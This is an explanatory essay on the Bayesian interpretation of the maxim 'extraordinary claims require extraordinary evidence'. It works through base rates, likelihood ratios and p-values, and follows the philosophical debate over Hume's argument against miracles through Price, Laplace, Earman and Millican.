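# "Extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence": the Bayesian reading and its limits

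## What does the maxim say when it is put in terms of probability?

"Extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence" is a maxim about how much support a surprising claim needs before anyone should believe it. People cite it most often against reports of the paranormal, such as levitation or visits by alien spacecraft, but scientists also use it against one another. *Do Extraordinary Claims Require Extraordinary Evidence?* (Deming, 2016) describes two researchers who used it in 2008 against the hypothesis that a comet or asteroid struck North America about 12,900 years ago and caused sudden cooling, even though there was already physical evidence for the hypothesis, including sediment rich in iridium. Deming objects that "extraordinary" has no agreed meaning, so anyone can apply it to any claim the majority doubts.

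The usual remedy is to read the maxim as a statement about probability. An extraordinary claim is one that was very improbable before the evidence came in, and extraordinary evidence is far more probable if the claim is true than if it is false. On this reading, the maxim follows from a short calculation.

The idea is much older than the wording. *Extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence* (O'Toole, 2021) lists versions going back to 1708, when Benjamin Bayly wrote that very extraordinary matters "will require a very extraordinary proof". David Hume based an argument against miracles on a similar idea in 1748, and the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace wrote in 1810 that the more extraordinary a fact is, the stronger the proofs it needs. The sociologist Marcello Truzzi published "extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof" in 1975. By 1977 the astronomer Carl Sagan was using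 the version with "evidence". His book *Broca's Brain* (1979) made it famous but did not define "extraordinary".

### From prior odds to posterior odds

A person's *credence* in a claim is their degree of belief in it, expressed as a probability from 0 to 1. The *prior* is their credence before taking a piece of evidence into account, and the *posterior* is their credence afterwards. When more evidence arrives, the posterior becomes the new prior.

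The arithmetic is easier with *odds*, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 1 in 1,000 is odds of 1 to 999, and a probability of 90% is odds of 9 to 1.

The strength of a piece of evidence is its *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Suppose a dog barks on 80% of the nights when a stranger comes to the door and on 4% of other nights. Barking then has a likelihood ratio of 20 in favour of a stranger. Evidence with a ratio of 1 has no bearing on the claim, and evidence with a ratio below 1 counts against it.

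To see how the three quantities fit together, write H for the claim, E for the evidence and P(H | E) for the probability of H given E. There are two ways to work out the probability that H and E are both true. One can start from E and multiply by the probability of H given E, or start from H and multiply by the probability of E given H. The answers must agree:

P(E) × P(H | E) = P(H) × P(E | H)

The same goes for the denial of H:

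P(E) × P(not-H | E) = P(not-H) × P(E | not-H)

Dividing the upper equation by the lower one removes P(E):

P(H | E) / P(not-H | E) = [P(H) / P(not-H)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | not-H)]

In words:

**posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio**

This is the odds form of Bayes' rule, named after the eighteenth-century clergyman Thomas Bayes. The mathematics is uncontroversial; the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) calls the theorem behind it a triviality. The odds form is convenient because it leaves out P(E), the overall probability of seeing the evidence whether or not H is true. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic*, P(E) is usually difficult or even impossible to assess.

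On the Bayesian reading of the maxim, a claim with prior odds of 1 to N has posterior odds of L to N after evidence with a likelihood ratio of L. The claim therefore becomes more probable than not only if L is greater than N. A posterior probability of 90% means odds of 9 to 1, which requires a likelihood ratio of 9N. A posterior probability of 99% requires a ratio of 99N.

No threshold separates extraordinary claims from ordinary ones. To become more likely than not, a claim at odds of 1 to 2 needs a ratio above 2, and a claim at odds of 1 to a million needs a ratio above a million. Supporting evidence with a ratio below N still multiplies the odds by as much as it would for a more believable claim, so the person who hears it should keep the gain and wait for more.

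The reading also partly answers Deming by giving "extraordinary" an exact definition, "having a low prior". The answer is only partial because people's priors differ with what they already know or believe. The blog post *Extraordinary Claims Require Extraordinary Evidence (ECREE), Part 1* accepts that the same claim can therefore be extraordinary to some people and not to others. Its example is a healing miracle that believers attribute to the Virgin Mary, which a Catholic may find far less improbable than an atheist does.

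### A test for a rare condition

In *Earman on Hume on Miracles*, the philosopher Millican gives an example in which all the numbers are known. A genetic condition affects one person in a million. A test for it gives the right answer 99.9% of the time, both for people who have the condition and for people who do not. Fred, who has no other reason to think he is ill, tests positive. How worried should he be?

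The prior odds are 1 to 999,999. A positive result has a probability of 99.9% if Fred has the condition and 0.1% if he does not, so the likelihood ratio is 999. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives posterior odds of 999 to 999,999, or 1 to 1,001. Fred's chance of having the condition is 1 in 1,002.

Counting people gives the same result. If a billion people take the test, a thousand will have the condition, and 999 of those will test positive. The other 999,999,000 are healthy, but the test is wrong for one in a thousand of them, which makes 999,999 false positives. Only 999 of the 1,000,998 positive results are genuine.

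In Millican's experience, most people put Fred's chance of having the condition very high. Psychologists call this mistake the base-rate fallacy. A *base rate* is how often something occurs in a population (here, one in a million), and the fallacy is to ignore it when judging a single case. The Stanford Encyclopedia's article on Bayes' theorem attributes the error to confusing how much a piece of evidence adds with how much evidence there is in total. Fred's result makes the condition almost a thousand times more probable than it was, but the total evidence is still strongly against his having it.

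If the result had been negative, Fred's chance of having the condition would have dropped to about one in a billion. So a positive result is almost certainly wrong and a negative one is almost certainly right, even though the test is equally accurate on the sick and the healthy. A positive result would be believable on its own only if the condition affected more than one person in a thousand.

Real tests seldom have equal false-positive and false-negative rates. As Millican points out, an over-sensitive test might raise many false alarms but miss almost nobody who is ill. A single figure for "accuracy" doesn't show the two rates separately, and the likelihood ratio depends on both.

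### The same sum in logarithms

Long strings of multiplication are awkward, and logarithms turn them into addition:

log (posterior odds) = log (prior odds) + log (likelihood ratio)

The logarithm of the odds can be measured in *bits*, using base 2, or in *decibels*, using ten times the base-10 logarithm. One bit of evidence doubles the odds, and ten decibels multiply them by ten. Even odds are zero on both scales. Arbital's *Bayes' rule*, a page from a website of mathematical explanations, recommends the logarithmic form chiefly because it gives a better feel for how strong a piece of evidence is.

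Fred starts at about −20 bits, or −60 decibels. Each positive result adds about 10 bits, or 30 decibels. If he takes the test three times and every result is positive, his odds change as follows.

| Positive results | Odds | Probability | Bits | Decibels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 999,999 | 1 in 1,000,000 | −19.9 | −60 |
| One | 1 to 1,001 | 1 in 1,002 | −10.0 | −30 |
| Two | 999 to 1,001 | just under 50% | 0.0 | 0 |
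| Three | about 997 to 1 | 99.9% | +10.0 | +30 |

All three results carry the same weight, since they are equal steps on the logarithmic scale. In percentages, the first seems to do nothing, because it raises Fred's probability from 0.0001% to only 0.1%, while the third seems decisive. Their equal weight is a good reason not to discard evidence that leaves a claim improbable.

The additions are valid only if the errors are independent, meaning that one false alarm does not make the next more likely. If something harmless in Fred's blood triggers the test, it will do so every time, and the second and third results will add almost no evidence.

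Deming proposes that extraordinary evidence is simply an extraordinarily large number of observations. He argues that if people have seen a piece of lead fall a million times, it takes a million and one observations to establish that lead can hang in the air. He is right that extraordinary claims don't need a separate kind of evidence. But counting observations doesn't measure how much evidence there is. A thousand results with a shared flaw might not overcome odds of a million to one, though three independent results did.

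### Why the probability under the rivals matters most

Explaining the evidence perfectly does little by itself to support an unlikely claim, though people often defend such claims this way. The top of the likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true. It can't exceed 1, so once it is reasonably high, raising it further barely changes the ratio. The ratio can grow without limit only if the bottom, the probability of the evidence if the claim is false, shrinks toward zero.

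In Fred's case, reducing false alarms matters far more than catching more cases. If an improved test detected every case of the condition but still gave a false alarm for one healthy person in a thousand, the likelihood ratio would rise from 999 to 1,000, and Fred's chance of having the condition after one positive result would rise from 1 in 1,002 to 1 in 1,001. A test that missed half of all cases but gave a false alarm for only one healthy person in a million would have a ratio of 500,000, and a positive result would leave Fred with a chance of about 1 in 3.

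It follows that a claim at prior odds of 1 to N can become more probable than not only if the evidence would have a probability below 1 in N if the claim were false. This condition is demanding because "the claim is false" covers every other way the evidence could have come about, and evidence that is very improbable under one rival explanation may be unsurprising under another. The Stanford Encyclopedia's article on inductive logic describes evidence as supporting a hypothesis by undermining its competitors, and warns that investigators may not have thought of all the competitors.

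Evidence can also be strange without favoring the claim over its rivals. A double rainbow over the clinic on the day of Fred's test would be rare, but it is equally likely whether or not he has the condition, so its ratio is 1. Rare evidence supports a claim only when the claim makes that evidence more probable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with heart attacks. Suppose that severe chest pain and shortness of breath both accompany every heart attack. Chest pain is still much better evidence, because fewer people have it for other reasons.

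Strong evidence also doesn't have to be dramatic. The forum post *strong evidence is common* considers how hard it is for a stock trader to become confident of being in the top 1%. The prior odds are 1 to 99, so a likelihood ratio above 99 makes this more probable than not. The post suggests that an hour or so of calibration training, in which people practise matching their stated confidence to how often they are right, might supply a ratio of 50 for the claim that someone is much less overconfident than average. That figure is a guess, and doing well in such training is not the same as making money. But two independent pieces of evidence with a ratio of 10 each give a combined ratio of 100, and neither would seem extraordinary in the everyday sense.

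### p-values, sigma and Bayes factors

Scientific papers seldom give a likelihood ratio for the claim they test. More often they give a *p-value*. In *The ASA's Statement on p-Values*, the American Statistical Association informally defines this as the probability, under a specified statistical model, that a summary of the data would be at least as extreme as its observed value (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016). The model usually includes the assumption that any apparent effect is due to chance.

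A p-value is calculated by assuming that chance is the explanation, so it is not the probability that chance is the explanation. The calculation uses neither the prior nor the probability of the data if the claim is true. If Fred is healthy, the probability of a positive result is 0.1%, which amounts to a p-value of 0.001. But the probability that he is healthy, given the positive result, is 99.9%.

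The confusion is very common, even among people who teach statistics. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants and found it in every kind of group, from students to statisticians. In one of those studies, only 12.5% of statisticians and epidemiologists correctly answered both of two questions about whether a statistically significant result proves a hypothesis or gives its probability. Some of the questionnaires were themselves unclear, so the exact rates are somewhat uncertain.

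A result's *sigma* is its distance from what chance predicts, counted in standard deviations, the usual measure of scatter. If chance results follow the bell curve, about 4.6% of them lie at least two sigma away in either direction, and about 0.27% lie at least three sigma away. A figure in sigma is a p-value in different units, and it can be misread in the same way.

A *Bayes factor* is a likelihood ratio for hypotheses that leave some quantity open, though many writers use the two terms interchangeably. Suppose a coin lands heads ten times in a row. A fair coin does this once in 1,024 trials on average, so the ratio in favour of a coin that always lands heads is 1,024. But the claim might only be that the coin is biased, without specifying how much. To calculate the ratio, we then have to assume how plausible each degree of bias is and average over them. For the same ten tosses, the Bayes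 factor against a fair coin is about 93 if every chance of heads from 0 to 1 is equally plausible, and about 58 if the only bias considered is a 75% chance of heads.

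## Does Hume's argument against miracles survive a probabilistic reading?

David Hume's essay "Of Miracles", published in 1748 as a chapter of his *Enquiry concerning Human Understanding*, is the most famous precursor of the maxim. Philosophers still disagree about whether it contains a good argument. Millican (2017), in *Hume's Miracle Maxim*, lists several of the essay's admirers, including Don Garrett, who calls it "careful, detailed, and coherent". The philosopher of science John Earman argues in *Hume's Abject Failure* (2000) that the essay fails when its argument is put into the language of probability, which Hume's contemporaries were developing. Earman has no religious motive and thinks that few if any reported miracles deserve belief, but he objects to Hume's hope of dismissing them all with one general argument.

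### Proof against proof

Hume starts from the premise that a wise person "proportions his belief to the evidence", and that this evidence always comes from experience. This includes testimony, which we trust because we have found that witnesses' reports usually match the facts. Hume calls an argument from uniform experience a *proof* and one from mixed experience a *probability*.

Hume defines a miracle as a violation of a law of nature. Uniform experience supports the laws of nature, so he concludes that there is a proof against every miracle. He then supposes that the testimony for a miracle is so good that it would also be a proof if considered alone. In that case "there is proof against proof, of which the strongest must prevail", although the stronger proof loses force in proportion to the strength of the weaker one.

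From this Hume draws his own maxim, that no testimony can establish a miracle unless it is "of such a kind, that its falsehood would be more miraculous, than the fact" it reports. Even then, he adds, we must deduct the weaker side from the stronger and believe only as firmly as the remainder allows. If someone tells him that a dead man came back to life, Hume asks whether it is more probable that the speaker is lying or mistaken, or that it happened, and he rejects the greater miracle.

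### Does uniform experience make a miracle impossible?

Earman's first objection is that Hume's proof doesn't allow any evidence to count in favor of a miracle. He reads Hume as following a "straight rule" of induction: if people have examined enough As and found every one to be a B, the probability that all As are Bs is 1. A miracle is an exception to such a law, so on this rule its probability is exactly zero. Multiplying prior odds of zero by a likelihood ratio, however large, still gives zero, so even a thousand honest witnesses would make no difference. For this reason, the statistician Dennis Lindley advised against giving any factual claim a prior of exactly 0 or 1.

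Earman argues that scientists could not work under such a rule. Physicists have observed vast numbers of protons and have never verified that one decayed. Yet they spend time and money on experiments to detect proton decay, which would be inexplicable if uniform experience had already reduced its probability to zero.

A more cautious rule was available in Hume's lifetime. Richard Price, the minister who had Thomas Bayes's essay on probability published, attacked "Of Miracles" in 1767. On Bayes's assumptions, if something has happened in all n trials so far, the probability that it will happen in all of the next r is (n + 1) / (n + r + 1). Price imagined a solid of unknown construction that has landed on the same face a million times. The probability that it lands on that face on the next throw is 1,000,001 / 1,000,002, just short of certainty. The probability that it lands on that face in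 all of the next 1,000,001 throws is only one half.

This rule errs in the opposite direction. As r grows without limit, the probability falls to zero, so if there are infinitely many cases, the rule implies that every law is certain to have an exception somewhere. Earman would instead give the law itself a prior probability above zero. Uniform experience can then raise that probability towards 1, and a good enough report of an exception can still lower it.

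Hume's essay includes a case that is awkward for the straight rule. An Indian prince who has never been anywhere cold refuses to believe in frost. John Locke tells a similar story about a king of Siam, who concluded that the Dutch ambassador was lying when he said that water in the Netherlands could get hard enough to bear an elephant. The prince has only ever seen liquid water, so under the straight rule he should give ice a probability of zero, no matter how many travellers describe it.

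In the 1750 edition, Hume added the example of a prince who doubted the first reports of ice. He wrote that the prince "reasoned justly", but that very strong testimony could have persuaded him. Hume argued that ice was outside the prince's experience but not contrary to it, because the prince had never seen water in a Russian winter.

Earman tries several ways of making that distinction work, and none of them saves the rule. Defining "experience" as the experience of all humankind, which includes ice, does not help, because one person can learn of another's experience only through testimony, and Hume was weighing testimony against experience. Besides, if humans first evolved in a hot part of Africa, the whole species once knew no more about ice than the prince did. Limiting the rule to cases in which the circumstances are the same also fails, because no two cases are alike in every respect,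 and people need induction to find out which respects matter. In Earman's view, the prince should have started by giving ice a low probability above zero. He must have seen molten metal harden and vapour condense as they cooled, so he had some analogy for a solid form of water.

Millican, in a 2013 reply to Earman, says that Hume did not hold the straight rule. The chief evidence is a letter of 1761 in which Hume wrote that the proof against a miracle "implies no doubt", but added that proofs come in degrees and that a stronger one overcomes a weaker. Millican complains that Earman leaves out the addition. Earman does omit it where he first states the charge, but he quotes it a few pages later and has an answer. If proofs come in degrees, a well-confirmed law has a probability below 1, and a miracle differs only in degree from what Hume called a "marvel", a very unusual event. Hume allowed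 that testimony can establish marvels, so he would need some further reason why it could not establish miracles.

Hume's essay gives some support both to reading "proof" as certainty and to reading it as a very high probability. Hume says he would believe that the whole earth had once been dark for eight days if the testimony were extensive and uniform enough, which he could not say if he gave such an event a probability of zero. But he dismisses one set of well-attested cures by appealing to their "absolute impossibility". In editions before 1768 he also wrote that no testimony for a miracle could ever amount even to a probability, which he later changed to say only that none ever has. The high-probability reading fits more of the essay, so Hume probably did not mean to give miracles a probability of zero. On that reading, though, he rules out no miracle in advance, and his argument depends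 on how he proposes to weigh testimony against past experience.

### Hume's maxim in symbols

The weighing is the subject of Earman's second charge, which is that Hume's maxim, correctly translated, is trivial. Write M for the miracle and T for the fact that a witness has testified to it. "Establish" can be taken to mean "make more probable than not", and "more miraculous" to mean "less probable". By Bayes' rule, the testimony makes M more probable than not exactly when

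P(M) × P(T | M) > P(not-M) × P(T | not-M)

Hume's maxim compares the probability of the event with the probability that the testimony is false. Both phrases are ambiguous, and writers on Hume have interpreted them differently.

Price seems to have taken Hume to require that

P(M) > P(not-M | T)

The left side is the probability of the event before anyone testified, and the right side is the probability that it did not happen, given that someone has testified. Meeting this condition is sufficient to make an improbable event credible, but far from necessary. Suppose an event had a prior probability of one in a million and testimony has raised its probability to 10/11. The event is now quite credible, but it fails the condition because the probability that it did not happen, 1/11, is much more than one in a million. The testimony would have to raise the event's probability above 99.9999% to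 meet the condition. Price thought this showed that Hume was wrong.

Price's words also allow a second reading, which the mathematician Charles Babbage considered in 1838:

P(M) > P(T | not-M)

Earman (1993), in *Bayes, Hume, and Miracles*, points out that this condition is neither necessary nor sufficient. It is very nearly necessary, because P(not-M) is almost 1 for any miracle. It is not sufficient because it ignores how likely the witness would be to report the miracle if it had happened. Suppose an event has a prior of one in a million, and the probability that a witness would report it falsely is one in two million. The condition holds, but if the witness would report a real occurrence only one time in ten, a false report is five times as likely as a true one, and the probability of the event given the report is about 1 in 6.

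The philosophers Donald Gillies and Jordan Howard Sobel proposed in 1991 that Hume meant

P(M) > P(not-M and T)

This condition is necessary. If the testimony makes M more probable than not, then "M and T" must be more probable than "not-M and T", and M alone is at least as probable as "M and T". *'Hume's Theorem' Concerning Miracles* (Millican, 1993) shows that the condition is not sufficient, using the example of Psychic Sam, a fraud who advertises random predictions of lottery results. Suppose the organisers of a lottery print 9,999 tickets and sell 3,247. Each buyer has a 1 in 3,247 chance of winning, and Sam has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of naming any particular buyer's ticket. The condition holds because winning is more probable than a false prediction of winning. Yet a buyer whose number Sam has picked still has only a 1 in 3,247 chance of winning.

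Earman's own translation starts from the fact that, in Hume's examples, the witness has already spoken. Both probabilities should therefore take the testimony into account:

P(M | T) > P(not-M | T)

These two probabilities add up to 1, so the condition amounts to P(M | T) > 1/2. This is necessary and sufficient for testimony to make a miracle more probable than not, but only because it means the same thing. Hume's maxim is therefore a tautology on this translation. George Campbell, one of Hume's first critics, had already called the maxim "a most certain truth, though at the same time the least significant".

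| Who proposed the reading | Condition | Necessary? | Sufficient? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | P(M) > P(not-M given T) | No | Yes, if M was improbable |
| Babbage, perhaps Price | P(M) > P(T given not-M) | Very nearly | No |
| Gillies and Sobel | P(M) > P(not-M and T) | Yes | No |
| Earman | P(M given T) > P(not-M given T) | Yes | Yes, but trivially |

### Kinds of testimony

Millican rejects all four readings because each concerns a single statement by a single witness, whereas Hume wrote of testimony "of such a *kind*". Just before stating his maxim, Hume lists what makes one kind of testimony better than another: the number and character of the witnesses, whether they agree, and how they deliver their reports. He then weighs the testimony "considered apart and in itself" against the improbability of the event. Earman's formula does not separate the two. Both sides of the formula already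 include the result of the weighing, so it cannot describe how to do it.

Millican's alternative uses two numbers. Let f be the error rate of that kind of testimony, whatever it happens to be about, and let m be the probability of the event before anyone reports it. There are two ways in which a report of the event can come about:

- The event happens and the report is true, with probability m(1 − f).
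- The event does not happen and the report is false, with probability (1 − m)f.

The report is more likely to be true than false if

m(1 − f) > (1 − m)f

Multiplying out gives m − mf > f − mf. The term mf appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves

**f < m**

In words, the falsehood of that kind of testimony must be less probable than the event it reports. This is very close to what Hume wrote, and it is not a tautology, because someone can know both probabilities without thinking to compare them. For Fred's medical test, f was one in a thousand and m was one in a million, so a positive result should not convince him.

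The derivation depends on what Millican calls the Independence Assumption, that testimony of a given kind has the same error rate whatever it reports. For a yes-or-no question, this means that mistakes are equally common in both directions, which is often untrue. A person looking across a foggy Scottish loch at twilight may well mistake a floating log for a monster, but there is no reason to think they would be equally likely to mistake a monster for a log. Hume himself remarked on people's fondness for marvels, which should make false reports of miracles more common than false denials. The assumption also fails when a report can be false in many ways, as the announcement of a winning lottery number can.

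For that last reason, Millican (2025), in *Weighing Up Hume's 'Of Miracles'*, calls Hume's maxim "technically mistaken" and replaces it with a condition on the probability of the particular false report. He argues that the formula f < m captures what Hume thought and is correct for simple cases like Fred's, but he does not defend it as a general truth about testimony.

*The Failure of Mathematical Formulations of Hume's Maxim* (2021) argues that no formula is of any use. It agrees that Earman's version is empty and offers a counterexample to Millican's. A virus infects 2% of a population, and a test detects 90% of infected people and clears 99% of healthy ones. About 35% of positive results are wrong. That is much more than 2%, so f is greater than m, but a positive result is probably right.

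The example is sound, but it refutes Price's condition, not Millican's. Millican's f is the rate at which the test errs before anyone knows the result. Over the whole population, this rate is about 1.2%, which is below 2%, so his formula gives the right verdict. The article also objects that someone who knows that 35% of positive results are wrong need not compare that figure with anything. This is true, but calculating the 35% already requires combining the test's error rates with the rarity of the virus.

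### Evidence without numbers

A different defence is that Hume was not using mathematical probability at all, so translating his argument into mathematics cannot show that he made a mistake. Vanderburgh (2005), in *Of Miracles and Evidential Probability*, develops this idea from work by Dorothy Coleman and L. Jonathan Cohen. He agrees with Millican that a "proof" in Hume's sense is a very high grade of assurance that falls short of certainty, but he thinks these grades are not fractions between 0 and 1.

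His model is the law. Medieval jurists normally required two witnesses for a full proof and counted one witness as half a proof. Modern courts still ask for proof beyond reasonable doubt without giving it a percentage. The lowest point on such a scale is a lack of proof, whereas on the mathematical scale it is disproof. If the evidence for and against a claim is equally strong, a mathematician gives the claim a probability of one half, but Hume would say it has no probability.

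This difference bears on the second part of Hume's maxim, where he deducts the weaker side from the stronger. Earman calls that part nonsensical because P(M | T) already reflects the contrary evidence, so a further deduction would count it twice. Vanderburgh illustrates the problem with a die. The probability of not throwing a six is 5/6, and subtracting the 1/6 probability of throwing one leaves 4/6. That is wrong as a probability, but it makes sense as a measure of how far one side outweighs the other, with zero meaning an even balance.

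Bayesians commonly argue that degrees of belief must obey the rules of probability because anyone whose beliefs break them can be led into a "Dutch book", a set of bets that each look fair but together are certain to lose money. Vanderburgh replies that this argument assumes what it needs to prove, since it works only for people who already have numerical degrees of belief. He places the burden of proof on the Bayesians. He also observes that Hume read Price's criticisms, admired them and left his account as it was, but Hume did weaken "can ever" to "has ever" in 1768, the year after Price's book. Earman wonders whether Price prompted the change but finds the evidence unclear.

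This defence is a fair warning against reading modern formulas into an eighteenth-century text. It also casts doubt on the assumption that Hume would count a claim as "established" at 51%, when a good sceptic would suspend judgement. But Hume was less hostile to arithmetic than Vanderburgh suggests. In a passage that Vanderburgh quotes, Hume tells the reader to subtract the smaller number of observations from the greater "in order to know the exact force" of the better evidence. For the die, his remainder is the ordinary probability on another scale. If p is the probability of the likelier side, the remainder is 2p − 1.

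A scale without numbers also has to take account of numbers where they exist. A scale that treated Fred's positive result as a proof of illness would be wrong, because a count of true and false positives shows otherwise. The defence is most plausible where nobody has such counts, as with miracles. It protects Hume's essay from Earman's formulas but makes Hume's maxim much harder to apply, because it gives no way to compare the weight of a law of nature with the weight of a dozen witnesses.

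### A platitude or a warning?

Earman considers whether the useful lesson of Hume's maxim is simply that extraordinary claims require extraordinary proofs, but dismisses this as a platitude. A few years before Hume's essay, Peter Annet had written that an extraordinary history "should have more than common proof", and everyone on the other side of the debate agreed. Those who defended the resurrection of Jesus thought they had the very strong evidence it needed, but Hume never examined that evidence.

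Millican answered this kind of objection in 1993, seven years before Earman's book appeared, using the example of Fred's test. People who misjudge the test would presumably agree that a rare disease needs strong evidence, yet they ignore its rarity. So even a trivial principle can correct a common mistake. In his 2025 chapter, Millican credits Hume with identifying the base-rate fallacy long before psychologists named it, and says that the importance of base rates is arguably the argument's most important insight.

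Both are right, because they have different audiences in mind. Hume's maxim helps people who have forgotten the prior, but it won't persuade an opponent who has already taken the prior into account, as the better defenders of miracles had.

Earman shows that Hume's argument depends on how probable a false report is compared with the miracle itself. Suppose that uniform experience gives a miracle a prior of 10⁻²⁰, and that a devout witness would almost certainly proclaim it if it happened. The testimony then makes the miracle more probable than not only if the probability of a false report is below about 10⁻²⁰. In the second part of his essay, Hume uses stories of credulity and pious fraud to argue, in effect, that this probability is never anywhere near that low. For a lone enthusiast, this is hard to deny. Earman objects that Hume made the point in general terms, without showing that it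 held for particular witnesses, such as believers anxious to keep false miracles out of their religion. Several independent witnesses would be even harder to dismiss.

The prior of 10⁻²⁰ is open to dispute as well. Millican now thinks that Hume was wrong to treat miracles as extreme cases of improbable events. A Christian agrees with Hume that the dead stay dead, and needs this to be a law, since otherwise a resurrection would be no sign of God. They disagree about whether God once suspended the law, and we cannot settle that by counting ordinary deaths. Millican believes that we can still reasonably reject reports of miracles, but he does so instead because people have reported huge numbers of supernatural interventions over the centuries, and not one has clearly survived critical scrutiny where scrutiny was possible.

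That is still an argument from a base rate, but its *reference class*, the group of past cases from which the base rate is taken, now consists of reported interventions instead of dead people. This is a better choice than Hume's because it bears on the point in dispute. However, a believer who accepts even one of those interventions as genuine will get a different base rate from the same history, and Hume's maxim does not determine whose count is correct.

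## If every specific outcome is improbable, which claims are extraordinary?

Under Hume's maxim, a listener weighs the improbability of an event against the improbability that the witness is wrong. Richard Price's main objection, in the dissertation that Earman reprints, was that people rightly ignore this comparison every day. Suppose a lottery's organisers draw all 50,000 tickets one by one. The number of possible orders has more than 213,000 digits, so any particular order is almost infinitely improbable beforehand. Yet Price observed that the most ordinary testimony is enough to convince us of the order drawn. No witness is anywhere near reliable enough to pass Hume's test here, so nobody who applied it could believe a report of the result.

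The objection is also a problem for the Bayesian reading, which defines an extraordinary claim as one with a low prior. By that definition, a newspaper's report of the winning lottery number is an extraordinary claim, and so is almost every other detailed statement on the page.

Price also imagined a newspaper that is right two times in three when it reports uncommon events, such as a death by lightning or the birth of triplets. If it reports nine of them, about six happened, however rare they were. This is correct, but only because the two-in-three rate already applies to reports of uncommon events, so we needn't discount them further for being rare. It is harder to decide what to believe when we know only how often a witness is wrong in general.

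### Ticket 79 and the white ball

Earman takes his answer from Laplace, who published it in 1814. A box holds 1,000 numbered tickets. Someone draws one at random, and a witness who is wrong one time in ten says it was number 79. How probable is it that she is right?

In 10,000 such drawings, ticket 79 comes up about 10 times, and the witness reports it correctly in 9 of them. In the other 9,990 drawings she makes 999 mistakes. If she is equally likely to name any wrong number, each mistake has a 1 in 999 chance of being "79", so on average she makes one false report of 79. A report of 79 therefore has a 0.9 probability of being true.

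The size of the lottery makes no difference. With N tickets, the two ways in which the report can come about have these probabilities:

- Ticket 79 comes up and the witness says so: 1/N × 0.9
- Another ticket comes up and the witness says "79": (N − 1)/N × 0.1 × 1/(N − 1) = 1/N × 0.1

The probabilities of a true and a false report of 79 both contain the factor 1/N, so the odds that the report is true are 9 to 1 for any N. In Bayes' rule, the prior odds are 1 to N − 1 and the likelihood ratio is 9 × (N − 1). Adding tickets reduces the probability of a win for 79 and the probability of a false report of 79 by the same factor.

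Laplace then replaced the tickets with an urn containing one white ball and 999 black ones. The same witness says that the ball drawn was white. In 10,000 drawings, the white ball again comes up about 10 times, and she reports it correctly in 9. She makes 999 mistakes about the other drawings, all of them false reports of white, because that is the only mistake she can make about a black ball. Only 9 of the 1,008 reports of white are true, or 1 in 112. The likelihood ratio is just 9 however many black balls there are, so with a million balls in the urn, the probability that the report is true falls to about 1 in 111,000.

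The witness is equally accurate in both cases, and the events are equally improbable. The cases differ only in the share of her mistakes that produce this particular report, which is 1 in 999 for the ticket and all of them for the ball. Millican points out that the urn case would be more like the lottery if the witness wrongly believed that every ball was a different colour. She could then report many wrong colours, so she would seldom report white by mistake.

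Price missed this difference. He thought that if an honest witness is wrong one time in ten, any report she makes has a 9 in 10 chance of being true, and he applied this rule to a report of the single black ball in a heap with 99 white ones. The correct probability is 1 in 12. Price argued correctly that the eye judges a rare colour as well as a common one, but he ignored the base rate, as people do with Fred's test.

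Earman thinks miracles can resemble either case, depending on what a spectator would see if no miracle took place. A spectator would seldom mistake an empty lake for a man walking on water, but a man hanging over the lake from invisible wires would look exactly as if he were walking on it, so such tricks can explain the report wherever they are at all common.

### A witness with a bet

The result for ticket 79 holds only if the witness has no reason to prefer that number. Laplace also considered a witness who would gain from announcing 79, perhaps because of a bet, and supposed that one in nine of her false announcements would name it. Her 999 mistakes now include 111 false reports of 79, so the probability that she is right drops from 90% to 7.5%. That incentive should also make her less likely to miss a real 79, but even if she never missed one, the probability would rise only to 10 in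 121, or about 8%.

| Report, in 10,000 drawings | True reports | False reports | Probability that it is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Ticket 79", no preference | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| "Ticket 79", with a bet on it | 9 | 111 | 7.5% |
| "White ball" | 9 | 999 | 0.9% |

A much weaker preference for ticket 79 would also make the witness's report unreliable. If she named that ticket in 1% of her mistakes, she would make about ten false reports of it for every nine true ones.

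Price wrote that people would at once believe a report that number 1500 was the first drawn in a lottery, but would hesitate if they heard it was number 1, although the two are equally probable. He also described a man who says he passed through Guildhall during a lottery and heard the officials draw his own age, the day of the month and the date of the year together. Hardly anyone would believe him. If he gave only the numbers and his listeners noticed the coincidence themselves, they would have no more reason than usual to doubt him, because he would show no sign of having chosen the numbers to make a good story.

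### Millican's revised maxim

Millican illustrates the problem with a listener who hears on BBC radio on 8 April 1967 that Foinavon, a 100-to-1 outsider ridden by John Buckingham, has won the Grand National after a pile-up at the 23rd fence stopped all the leading horses. He supposes, ungenerously, that 5% of such announcements contain a mistake. At the bookmakers' odds, Foinavon's chance of winning was only about 1%, and the chance of the whole story was far smaller. Under Millican's formula for Hume's maxim, f < m, a listener should believe a report only if the probability of a mistake (f) is less than the probability of the event (m). The listener should therefore reject this report. Since any sensible listener would believe it, Millican concludes that the maxim is wrong.

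He finds the fault in the step of the derivation that sets the probability of a false report to (1 − m)f, the probability that the event does not happen multiplied by the probability of an error. This step treats every possible error as if it would produce the same false report. But if one of the favourites had won an unremarkable race, a mistaken announcer could have made countless different errors, and almost none of them would have involved Foinavon and a pile-up at the 23rd fence.

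The correct calculation uses the probability of this very report, as Bayes' rule does. With M for the event and T for the report, the rule requires P(M) × P(T | M) to exceed P(not-M) × P(T | not-M). P(T | M) cannot be more than 1, and P(not-M) is almost 1 for any very improbable event. So, near enough, the report can make the event more probable than not only if

**P(T | not-M) < P(M)**

According to Millican's revised maxim, testimony can establish a miracle only if, supposing the miracle did not happen, that kind of report of it would be even less probable than the miracle itself. Babbage considered the same inequality in 1838. It is very nearly necessary but not sufficient.

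In Laplace's examples, the reported event always has a probability of 1 in 1,000. If ticket 79 did not come up, an impartial witness has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of announcing it, so her report passes. The witness with a bet has a 1 in 90 chance of announcing it falsely, and the witness at the urn has a 1 in 10 chance of calling a black ball white, so both their reports fail.

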